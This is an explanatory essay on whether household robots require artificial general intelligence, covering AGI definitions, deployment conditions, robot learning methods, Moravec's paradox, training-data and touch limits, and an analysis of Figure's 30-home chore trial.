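# Household robots and artificial general intelligence: are they the same problem?

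## What counts as general intelligence and what counts as a deployed household robot

Household robots are machines that do domestic work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Some people think a robot that could work in any home would need AGI. Others think the obstacles are mostly engineering, cost and a lack of safety evidence.

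*Why 'home robots' are a lot further away than you think* (The Next Web, 2022) argued that a modern robot could change the same light bulb a million times, but that changing one "in any random consumer's home or workplace would require artificial general intelligence". Some people who build or study robots favor the engineering view instead. In *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), Jason Corso recommends that makers of home robots borrow the "self-driving car playbook" and release their machines in stages. Agility Robotics, in *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, treats capability, safety and cost as separate hurdles and wants to train robots in controlled workplaces first. Agility's humanoid already carries totes in warehouses, so this recommendation matches the company's own business plan.

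Cleaning and lawn-mowing robots already work in millions of homes. Rivière and Denain (2026) put their combined market at $10 billion in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. These robots are not general intelligences. The dispute over whether household robots and general intelligence are the same problem is about manipulation, which means handling objects, for example by grasping, folding, wiping or putting them away.

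### Definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" originally covered physical work. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that early usage included making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field narrowed the term as robotics fell behind computing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise says that AGI came to mean cognitive tasks when it became clear that machines would keep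 struggling to handle objects, and later came to mean whatever a person can do at an internet-connected computer. Physical work was therefore excluded partly because robots failed at it. The narrower definition may still be right, but this history makes it a poor premise for arguing that robots and AGI are unrelated.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter makes no exception for physical work, and cleaners, cooks and carers all do work of economic value. But the definition covers only "most" of this work, so if desk work makes up more than half of the total, a system could qualify without being able to lift a plate. It is also unclear whether housework counts as economically valuable, since most people do their own for nothing but would pay for a substitute. Morris and colleagues doubt that the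 charter implies robotics, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what a sentence written three years earlier meant. The definition may also matter less than it did. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles published by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 put less weight on AGI. OpenAI's *Our principles* does still mention "other AGI efforts".

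In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by performance and generality, so that a "Competent AGI" must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. One of their six principles for defining AGI is "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks" (metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help). Physical ability, they write, "increases a system's generality, but should not be considered a necessary prerequisite". One reason to compare AI with skilled adults, which Benjamin Todd gives in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. For household work, it makes little difference whether the comparison is with skilled adults or random ones, since most adults can unload a dishwasher.

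*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also explicitly excludes motor skills and touch, because its subject is "the capabilities of the mind" rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for it with ten groups of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, visual processing and speed. The paper notes that its AGI score does not directly predict automation.

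That contrast between mind and actuators leaves out control of the body. If a person steering a robot's arms from another room can put the glasses away but the robot's own software cannot, the arms are good enough and the missing part is control. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities do not include this control, and it is hardly a matter of motors and sensors either.

Google DeepMind has since included motor control in its account of general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, divides general intelligence into ten faculties and compares a system on each with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. One faculty, generation, covers "speech, text, motor movements, and computer control actions", and the appendix lists "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". Motor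 control has a modest place in this faculty, beside computer control and tool use under action, which is itself listed beside text, audio and thought. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine scores within a faculty, and that choice determines whether a system with no motor skill could still beat the median person. They do not work out touch in this first version because, they write, its importance for intelligent behavior "remains unclear".

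Other proposals from 2026 differ in how they treat physical tasks. Andrew Ng's test for AGI, in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), assigns the candidate several days of work on a computer with a browser and Zoom, so it doesn't cover physical housework. *Physical AI* (2026) names a separate goal, "Physical AGI", which combines understanding and learning with "reliable action in the physical world" and must solve unfamiliar problems about as well as capable people do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, object that the phrase "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones such as locomotion. They would drop the term AGI and aim instead for an intelligence that can learn to outdo people at "anything important that we can do", measured by how fast it learns new tasks.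 By that measure, a robot's failure to load a dishwasher today would matter less than how long it needed to learn.

People sometimes confuse these definitions with the causal claim that a machine must have a body to *become* generally intelligent. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" and points out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. Those agents are also all alive, so the examples alone cannot show which shared feature is responsible for their intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow that a body may prove critical on some paths to AGI. In that case, robots would matter for training AGI, even under a definition that doesn't require it to do chores.

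*Physical AI* defines Physical AGI in a way that requires capable household robots, so without them there is no Physical AGI. Under the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the absence of such robots has no direct bearing on whether AGI exists. Both conclusions follow from the wording of the definitions and add no knowledge about robots or AI. Whether household robots and AGI are difficult to build for the same reasons remains an open question under every definition. A robot may fail in an unfamiliar kitchen because it lacks an ability that would also help AI systems learn and plan elsewhere, in which case progress on one problem should bring progress on the other. It may instead fail because its fingertips cannot feel a wet glass slipping, or because nobody has recorded enough examples of hands emptying cutlery baskets. A robot that works well may still stay in the warehouse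 because no insurer will cover it. Better reasoning would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

### Four conditions of deployment

Deployment, in what follows, means regular use by paying customers without the developer's staff standing by. A household robot gets there only if all of these hold:

- Skill: it can do the chore in a home that its training data did not include.
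- Reliability: it does the chore time after time, with few moments when a person must step in.
- Safety: someone has shown, with evidence that outsiders can check, that it is acceptably safe around the people who live there.
- Cost: its work is worth more to the customer than the robot costs to buy and run.

The list is close to that of Rivière and Denain, who judge robots on reliability, speed, cost and "transfer" to new places and objects. They reserve the term "production deployment" for commercial systems that have proven their economic value and meet their field's safety and quality thresholds. Here, speed counts as part of cost. They estimate that a home robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing any of its value.

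Morris and colleagues include none of this in AGI. Another of their principles is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", because requiring real-world use would add legal and social hurdles unrelated to ability. They note that OpenAI's definition, which stresses economic value, does seem to imply deployment.

Unloading a dishwasher shows how a robot could meet some of the conditions without meeting others. The Decoder reported that a humanoid from the robot maker Figure took 61 consecutive actions to unload and reload one. In an unfamiliar home, the robot has to deal with a different door latch, a rack that sticks, and cupboards organized in a way only the family understands. Part of the skill is knowledge, and Rivière and Denain expect ordinary language and vision models to take on more of it, such as deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a plan. Separating two wet bowls also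 takes dexterity. Rivière and Denain suspect that a new kitchen may be easier to handle than changes in what it contains, such as different dishes, dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty.

Now suppose the robot has the skill, and each of the 61 actions succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the job, the whole chore succeeds with probability 0.99⁶¹, or about 54%. At 99.9% per action, it succeeds 94% of the time, which for a nightly chore still means a failure about every two and a half weeks. This calculation overstates the failure rate, since a robot can often notice a missed grasp and try again. Still, it shows why a film of one clean run is weak evidence of reliability, even though it is good evidence of skill in that kitchen.

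The safety condition can fail even if both of those hold. There are knives in the cutlery basket, the open door is at shin height, and a toddler may wander in. The condition requires evidence, and a robot may be harmless without anyone being able to prove it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's advice "to not come closer than 3 meters to a full size walking robot". Few kitchens are large enough for people to keep that distance.

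If emptying the dishwasher takes a person five minutes a day and the household values an hour at $20, the chore is worth about $600 a year. A $20,000 robot would need some 33 years to earn back its price on that chore alone, not counting repairs. To meet the cost condition, a robot this expensive has to do many chores, and people associate that breadth with general intelligence. A cheap device that only emptied dishwashers would not need such breadth, just as robot vacuum cleaners don't.

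Forecasts about home robots often concern different milestones. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem". Six months later Brooks wrote that "we are more than ten years away from the first profitable deployment" of humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Scientific American presents the two forecasts as a broad disagreement, and on dexterity they probably do disagree. But Brooks was forecasting profitable deployment, so he could still be right about the market even if a laboratory solved Huang's problem on time.

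### How a robot learns a chore

The companies that attempt the hardest household tasks now start from large pretrained networks, in Rivière and Denain's account, and adapt them to the job. A common design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a policy:

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]

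Here oₜ is the robot's input at time t, consisting of the camera images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ ("put the mugs away") and the state of the robot's joints qₜ. The network assigns a probability to each possible Aₜ, a chunk of the next H movements. The robot carries out a chunk, takes new images and computes the next chunk. Most of these models use only the current input, so unless the designers add a memory, the network has no record of which cupboard the robot has already opened.

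Training begins with pretraining on pictures and text from the web, a step that robots share with chatbots. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes how the model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, was built from a network of three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had broad visual understanding and language comprehension before it was trained on any robot data. A second round of pretraining then used recordings from seven kinds of robot doing hundreds of tasks, about 10,000 hours in all by Kadam and Parsa's count.

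People make most such recordings by teleoperation, which means controlling a robot from a distance. The operator, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, moves the robot's arms through the chore while a computer stores the camera images and the movements together. The network then learns to imitate the operator by predicting the movements from the images. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) calls this method "labor-intensive and costly". The method also yields a limited variety of behavior.

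Developers therefore look for cheaper sources of training data. One is video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership to collect training data with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American, doubts how much robots can learn this way, since pictures of people doing things do not give "the actual detailed motions that the humans are performing". Another source is simulation, where a robot can practice thousands of times faster than a real one. But small errors in simulating details such as friction or the give of a soft material can make the skill fail on real hardware.

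Developers call a test zero-shot when they try the robot in a place or on objects absent from its training data and give it no further training. Companies apply the term to different kinds of novelty. Figure uses it for transfer from human video to a robot, when no robot had demonstrated the behavior. Other kinds of novelty include a home the robot has never entered and an unfamiliar set of pans. A robot can pass one of these tests and fail another. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

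A robot that learns only by copying demonstrations has a weakness that better demonstrations do not remove, which Physical Intelligence explains in *π∗0.6* (2025). Sooner or later, the robot will place its gripper slightly wrong. This puts it in a situation slightly different from any in its recordings, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake, and the errors compound until the task fails. A chatbot that gives a single answer is less exposed to this problem because it does not have to act repeatedly in a world that its own mistakes have changed.

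Physical Intelligence's remedy has two parts. In the first, the robot works by itself while an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong. These corrections show how to recover from the mistakes that this particular robot makes, which demonstrations by a skilled operator seldom do. In the second, the robot practices through reinforcement learning, receiving a reward based on how each attempt turned out. The hard part is working out which action caused the success or failure. In the company's example, the robot fails to insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, but the real mistake may have been an awkward grip much earlier.

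To trace the fault, the engineers train a second network, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. An action has a positive "advantage" if it brings the robot closer to finishing and a negative one if it sets the robot back. The main network then trains on all the attempts, with each action labelled with its advantage, so that failed attempts are useful data too. When the robot is working, the software prompts the network for high-advantage actions only.

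Teleoperation can also get the chore done. 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000, and it "still needs help", as Merritt reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). The help can come from a person elsewhere, as 1X promises on its website: "For any chore it doesn't know, you can schedule a 1X Expert" (quoted in The NESS, 2025). The customer then gets the chore done, but the robot is not yet deployed for that chore, because the developer's staff are doing the work. Their hours add to the cost of the service, and the session helps to train the robot.

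## Why AI reasoning has advanced faster than robot dexterity

On September 5, 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where they break down. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Twelve days later, Figure published the results of a test in which its humanoid robot tried to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes it had never entered before. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

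The two results measure different things. The agents needed only one correct proof and could discard any number of failed ones. OpenAI had also set them to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems, and according to company figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), less than half of their output went to Navier–Stokes. Figure's 56% is an average over all attempts, which is the right measure for a robot that must do the dishes every night. The contrast would remain even if both results were measured the same way, because most adults can make a bed and almost none could solve a Millennium Prize problem in any number of attempts.

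### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec explained the gap by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and large, mostly unconscious parts of the human brain hold the results. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and people are not yet good at it. Catching a ball feels easy because the brain does an enormous amount of work that the catcher never notices, while long division feels hard because brains are so badly suited to it that a simple machine can beat them. William Shanks, for example, spent years computing pi by hand to 707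 decimal places, but the result, published in 1873, was wrong after the 527th. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation in the brain to making small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and a simple machine to a shallow pan, where ripples are much easier to make.

Moravec's essay *Robots That Rove* gives another reason, which does not depend on evolution. A mobile robot is hard to program because it wanders through a varied world, "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan".

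In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), Eric Jang, then a roboticist at Google, counted the skills in a video he had recorded of opening a bag of dates. He found about 14 in 36 seconds, including adjusting a slipping grip and using the thumb knuckles to force the seal apart. Most were apparent only when he went through the video frame by frame. Google's teams had needed two to three years to build a system for just one such skill, grasping. At that pace, the other 13 would take 26 to 39 years if engineers built them one after another. Newer networks learn many skills from the same recordings, so this estimate is no longer a useful forecast, but Jang's count still shows how poorly people judge the difficulty of what they do with their hands.

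In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan first objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, score how hard each is for people and for machines, and look for a negative correlation. AI researchers have instead generalized from the tasks that interest them. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and rarely discuss those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves mostly tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox would seem true even if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated.

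Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as the block-stacking planner STRIPS, worked only in tiny worlds with fully specified rules. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox count among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that machines may be unable to learn abstract reasoning separately from the older abilities that human reasoning depends on.

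The last criticism of Moravec's paradox is that it gives people false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough existed when Moravec's book came out. Someone who now expects robots to stay clumsy because dexterity is hard could be making the same mistake.

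The selection argument refutes the paradox as a general law about tasks, but it does not explain the gap between mathematics and manipulation, because researchers never neglected manipulation. Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961, and people have worked on the problem ever since. The warning about false comfort also holds, since the paradox does not predict when machines will master a task. Narayanan's speculation about reasoning has held up less well. Language models learned to reason from text, without bodies, and even Brooks, who thinks humanoids are badly overhyped, grants that the models became proficient without any of the grounding in physical experience that researchers had expected them to need.

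The historical observation still holds, and it is still good advice not to judge a task's difficulty by how it feels. But the evolutionary explanation needs revising for machines that learn from examples. For these machines, whether anyone recorded a skill matters more than how long it took to evolve. People have been writing down their reasoning for thousands of years, but nobody has described how to hold a wet glass in enough detail for a machine to copy, because people don't know how they do it.

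### Training data

In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A rough check for text alone suggests that this is plausible. Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would read 126 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had taken most of a year to collect. At that rate, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

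The 100,000-year figure is more useful as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, since nobody expects the rate to stay the same. Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that teleoperation yields only one hour of data for each hour of work. Collecting 100,000 years of data, or 876 million hours, would therefore require $17.5 billion in operators' wages alone at $20 an hour. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* counts tokens (the small units into which models divide data) instead of hours, and estimates that collecting robot data on the scale of a language model's would cost only about $1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum. It is less clear that 100,000 years is the right target. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than chatbots because physical work is more complex, but an hour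 of video also contains far more raw information than an hour of reading.

The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg recommends this approach, in which robots earn money at a narrow job while collecting data that helps them learn related jobs. But handling parcels is very different from handling duvets, and a robot must already be useful at some job before it can collect data this way.

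Simulation is a cheaper source of practice data. Goldberg reports that simulated training works well for walking and even backflips, but poorly for handling objects. This counts against Moravec's explanation. If a skill's age determined how hard it was for machines, walking should have been harder than handling objects, because animals walked long before any of them had hands. The availability of accurate practice data better explains why walking has been easier.

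The other large source is video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but Goldberg doubts that it shows hand movements in enough detail. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026) still described a massive shortage of training data.

Figure's reply is a dataset called Index, made up of recordings of people doing physical activities. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, it gains about 2,100 years of recordings per year and would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years. To test whether the recordings help, Figure trained two models with the same design on the same examples of the chores, but trained one of them on Index first. In the unfamiliar homes, the model trained on Index succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for the other model.

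Despite Goldberg's doubts, this is good evidence that a robot can learn something useful from recordings of people, though it comes from the company that sells the robot. The weaker model had no pretraining of any kind, whereas Figure's previous model started from a network already trained on web images and text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much human recordings add to that more usual starting point. The result also provides little evidence about fine finger work, since none of the three chores requires much of it.

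A lack of data is hard to separate from a lack of intelligence. A 20-year-old can make any bed after 20 years of experience, not 100,000, though Moravec might add the billion years of evolution that shaped the brain. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would not be held back by today's robot datasets. Language models also learn inefficiently, but they succeeded because enough text was available. The shortage of robot data therefore explains why reasoning advanced first, but the need for so much data is a weakness of current AI in both fields.

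### Automatic checking

A long proof can take human experts months to check. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that makes each step explicit enough for a computer to verify. Another OpenAI model wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours, and Quanta Magazine reports that this version gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Fast, automatic checking can speed up progress both during and after training. During training, a model can attempt a vast number of problems and receive a reward whenever the checker accepts an answer. Afterward, developers can run thousands of agents at once and keep the answers that pass. Programmers have a similar but less rigorous check, because a computer can run new code against a set of tests. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such "verifiers" limits AI in fields like law, where no system can write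 millions of arguments and learn immediately which ones are good.

It is unclear how much automatic checking contributed to the Navier–Stokes result. In the account Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution after 88 hours and the Lean work came next, so Lean seems to have confirmed the proof without guiding the search. Automatic checks may have mattered more during the model's training.

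No tool checks a folded shirt the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A camera and a vision model can probably judge whether the sleeves are tucked in, but only after the robot has worked for a minute or more, and then someone has to unfold the shirt. A proof that Lean accepts stays correct, whereas one good fold is only modest evidence that the robot will fold the next shirt well. A laboratory can also generate 10,000 proofs and keep the one that passes, but a household cannot let a robot carry a full glass across the carpet 10,000 times and keep only the best attempt.

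Robots do improve when they get feedback. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* cites several research projects in which reinforcement learning raised success rates on particular tasks to as much as 100%. Robots mostly lack an easy way to measure success. More intelligent software could do some of the measuring by judging the videos, but a person or another robot would still have to unmake the bed before each new attempt.

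### Touch and hands

Brooks objects that more data will not help the humanoid companies if the data leaves out touch. Machine learning's earlier successes came in areas where people already knew how to capture the relevant signal, store it and reproduce it somewhere else. Speech recognition built on decades of telephone engineering, in which engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Image recognition relied on the digital camera and on a network design that borrowed from research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and language models relied on writing. No comparable technology exists for touch, so a company that films people's hands records how they move but not what they feel.

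A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors sensitive to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match that she cannot pick up from the table, and takes about four times as long.

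She does light the match eventually, and Rivière and Denain estimate that this slowness would be acceptable for a robot working in an empty home. But the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, and she had learned to use matches when she could feel with her fingertips. The demonstration shows that a skilled person can partly make up for lost touch. It is weaker evidence about whether a robot could learn the skill without touch.

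*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* replies to Brooks that "everyone knows this" and that the hardware is already changing. Figure's newer robot has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's NEO can estimate force from the tension in its artificial tendons. Cameras near the hand can also make up for some of the missing sense of touch by showing an object bending or shifting in the grip when the robot's head camera cannot see it. Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that touch sensing and palm cameras let its robot pick out single pills and dispense exact volumes from a syringe, which it could not do before. These results somewhat undercut Brooks's forecast, but they support the underlying claim that vision from a distance is not enough.

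Better sensors do not fully solve the data problem, because a teleoperator demonstrating a task usually cannot feel what the robot's fingers are touching. A group at MIT has tried to get around this with a glove that carries a robot hand about 10 centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers directly and feels the forces on their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record the contact. Reinforcement learning is another way around the problem, since a robot practicing by itself can use all its sensors.

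Touch sensing is probably not the main obstacle for the chores in Figure's trial. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks's, notes that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force at the wrist, no finger sensing and only 1 to 3 centimeters of precision. Figure's robot still failed 44% of the time across towels, beds and toys. Touch should matter much more for buttoning a shirt or scrubbing a pan.

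Robot dexterity lags mostly because of a shortage of sensors, durable fingers and recordings. Brooks also raises a problem closer to intelligence. Current robots mostly learn to turn what they sense now into what they do next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it along the way. If Brooks is right, adding more sensors to the hand would still leave an unsolved control problem.

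### Time limits and the cost of practice

The Navier–Stokes agents could take 88 hours to find an answer. A robot trying to catch a glass that slides off a 90-centimeter counter has about 0.4 seconds before the glass hits the floor. Figure's *Helix* describes one way to deal with the time limit. A slower model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast network converts its output into movements 200 times a second. Both run on low-power chips inside the robot, which The Robot Report says reduces delay, but the robot has far less computing power than a data center.

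A system could therefore know what to do and still drop the glass, because it lacks fast, efficient computing rather than the kind of intelligence a written exam measures. But this explains few of the failures with laundry, because folding a towel doesn't require quick reactions. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which Figure's robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

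Getting enough practice is a more general problem for robots. OpenAI could copy its agents 10,000 times without building anything. Willison estimates that the output of the whole effort would have cost about $15 million at the public price of a weaker model. Ten thousand humanoids at NEO's price of $20,000 each would cost $200 million to buy. If they then worked nonstop for the same 88 hours, together they would record about 100 years of experience, a thousandth of Goldberg's gap.

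The robots would also need rooms to work in and people to put the toys back on the floor, and they would break things. At five minutes each, 420 attempts would keep one robot busy for 35 hours, not counting the time to reset the room. Engineers need thousands of attempts to tell whether a change has raised the success rate from 56% to 58%, because with only 420, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A software team can often run thousands of tests overnight. For a robotics team, the same comparison can take weeks of robot time, which slows research even when the researchers, or the AI systems helping them, have plenty of good ideas.

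## What robots can do in homes they have never seen

Figure's September 2026 trial is probably the best public evidence on whether a robot can do chores in an unfamiliar home, because it covered many homes, gave no credit for unfinished work and counted the failures. The company tested its Figure 03 humanoid with a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, called the ability to work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics".

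### Figure's trial in 30 homes

The robot attempted each of three chores 140 times. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary of Figure's write-up on a Korean developers' forum, gives the rules:

- Toys: put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- Towels: fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
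- Bed: place two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet out, with a limit of one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, so a folded towel that missed the basket was a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put the towels down without straightening them, and messed up the bedding.

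Figure gave the same test to the model that had skipped pretraining on Index, its dataset of human activity.

| Chore | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text puts the overall rate without pretraining at 9%, but 35 successes in 420 attempts is 8.3%.

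The toys had the lowest score, but they are probably not the hardest things to handle, because a robot that must put away 14 toys has 14 chances to fail. If failures were independent, a 40% success rate for the whole chore would mean about 94% per toy, compared with 89% per towel. The robot could recover from some mistakes. In one video that 智东西 describes, it missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. In others, it backed away to find a better stance or walked around the bed to finish from the other side.

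Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, and that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. Sunday reports that its robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) points out that the two scores are not comparable, since each of Sunday's attempts involved a single garment. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row successfully about 96% of the time. That is far above 62%, although the calculation doesn't adjust for differences in fabrics, surroundings or scoring.

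### What "zero-shot" meant

The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had been trained on the chores. Figure trained a separate version of the Helix 2.5 network for each of the three chores, using examples recorded elsewhere, and used each version unchanged in all 30 homes. No single version did all three chores, and none worked out how to make a bed from an instruction alone.

Figure collected no data in the test homes. It obtained the toys, towels and bedding beforehand. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the examples for the three chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

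Index itself could include the test chores, though according to 腾讯科技 none made up more than 1.90% of it. At the rate Index is growing, 1.90% of one year's recordings would still be 40 years of, say, towel folding. The pretrained model may therefore have been trained on far more towel folding than any person has done, although it learned from recordings of people and not from controlling a robot.

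The trial did not test whether the robot could do a chore it had not been trained to do. That matters for the comparison with general intelligence, but much less for a customer. A human cleaner has also folded towels before arriving at a new client's home, and a robot that needed new recordings and retraining at every address would be very hard to sell.

The conditions were also fairly easy. The reviewer at 极客公园 was impressed by the result but thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show homes. In the tidying video, a person hands the robot its basket.

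### How precise the 56% figure is

If all 420 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger. Attempts in the same home share a bed height, a floor and the lighting, so a home that causes one failure will probably cause others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per home (14 on average) and ρ is the correlation between results in the same home. If ρ were 0.1, the 420 attempts would be worth about 183 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 49–64%. If it were 0.2, the interval would be 47–65%. The correlation is unlikely to be extreme, because the robot succeeded at least once in every home.

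These intervals are also valid only if the 30 homes are a fair sample. Figure chose the homes, all in one region, so the success rate in a small flat in Naples or a farmhouse in Iowa could be well outside any of these ranges. The benefit of pretraining is much more certain, because a difference of 237 successes to 35 is far too large for a few unusual homes to explain.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, says Figure's results prove that learning by imitation does not generalize, because he thinks a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time. This definition makes reliability part of generalization, so a robot that failed 44% of the time in its own laboratory would also count as failing to generalize. A more informative measure is how much worse a robot does in a new home than in a familiar one.

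### New homes compared with familiar ones

Figure made a rough comparison of this kind by training its previous model, Helix 02, on data from the place where it would be tested. Helix 2.5 was tested in homes it had never seen and matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much chore-specific data. This means unfamiliar surroundings probably explain only a small part of Helix 2.5's failures. But the two models had different pretraining, so Helix 02's weaknesses may have cancelled out the advantage of training for the test location.

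*π0.5* (2025) describes an earlier, cleaner experiment by Physical Intelligence, which trained versions of a model on data from different numbers of places and tested them in new ones. Performance improved steadily as the number of places rose. The version trained on about 100 places did nearly as well as a model whose training data included the test rooms. The training data included only about 400 hours from the type of mobile robot used in the test, along with recordings from other robots, web images and text.

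The company used mock rooms for controlled comparisons and real homes for a final check. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports that the robots in the real homes consistently managed to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. They received only a short command and worked out the steps themselves. The company called the model "far from perfect" and said it often made mistakes in choosing what to do and in moving.

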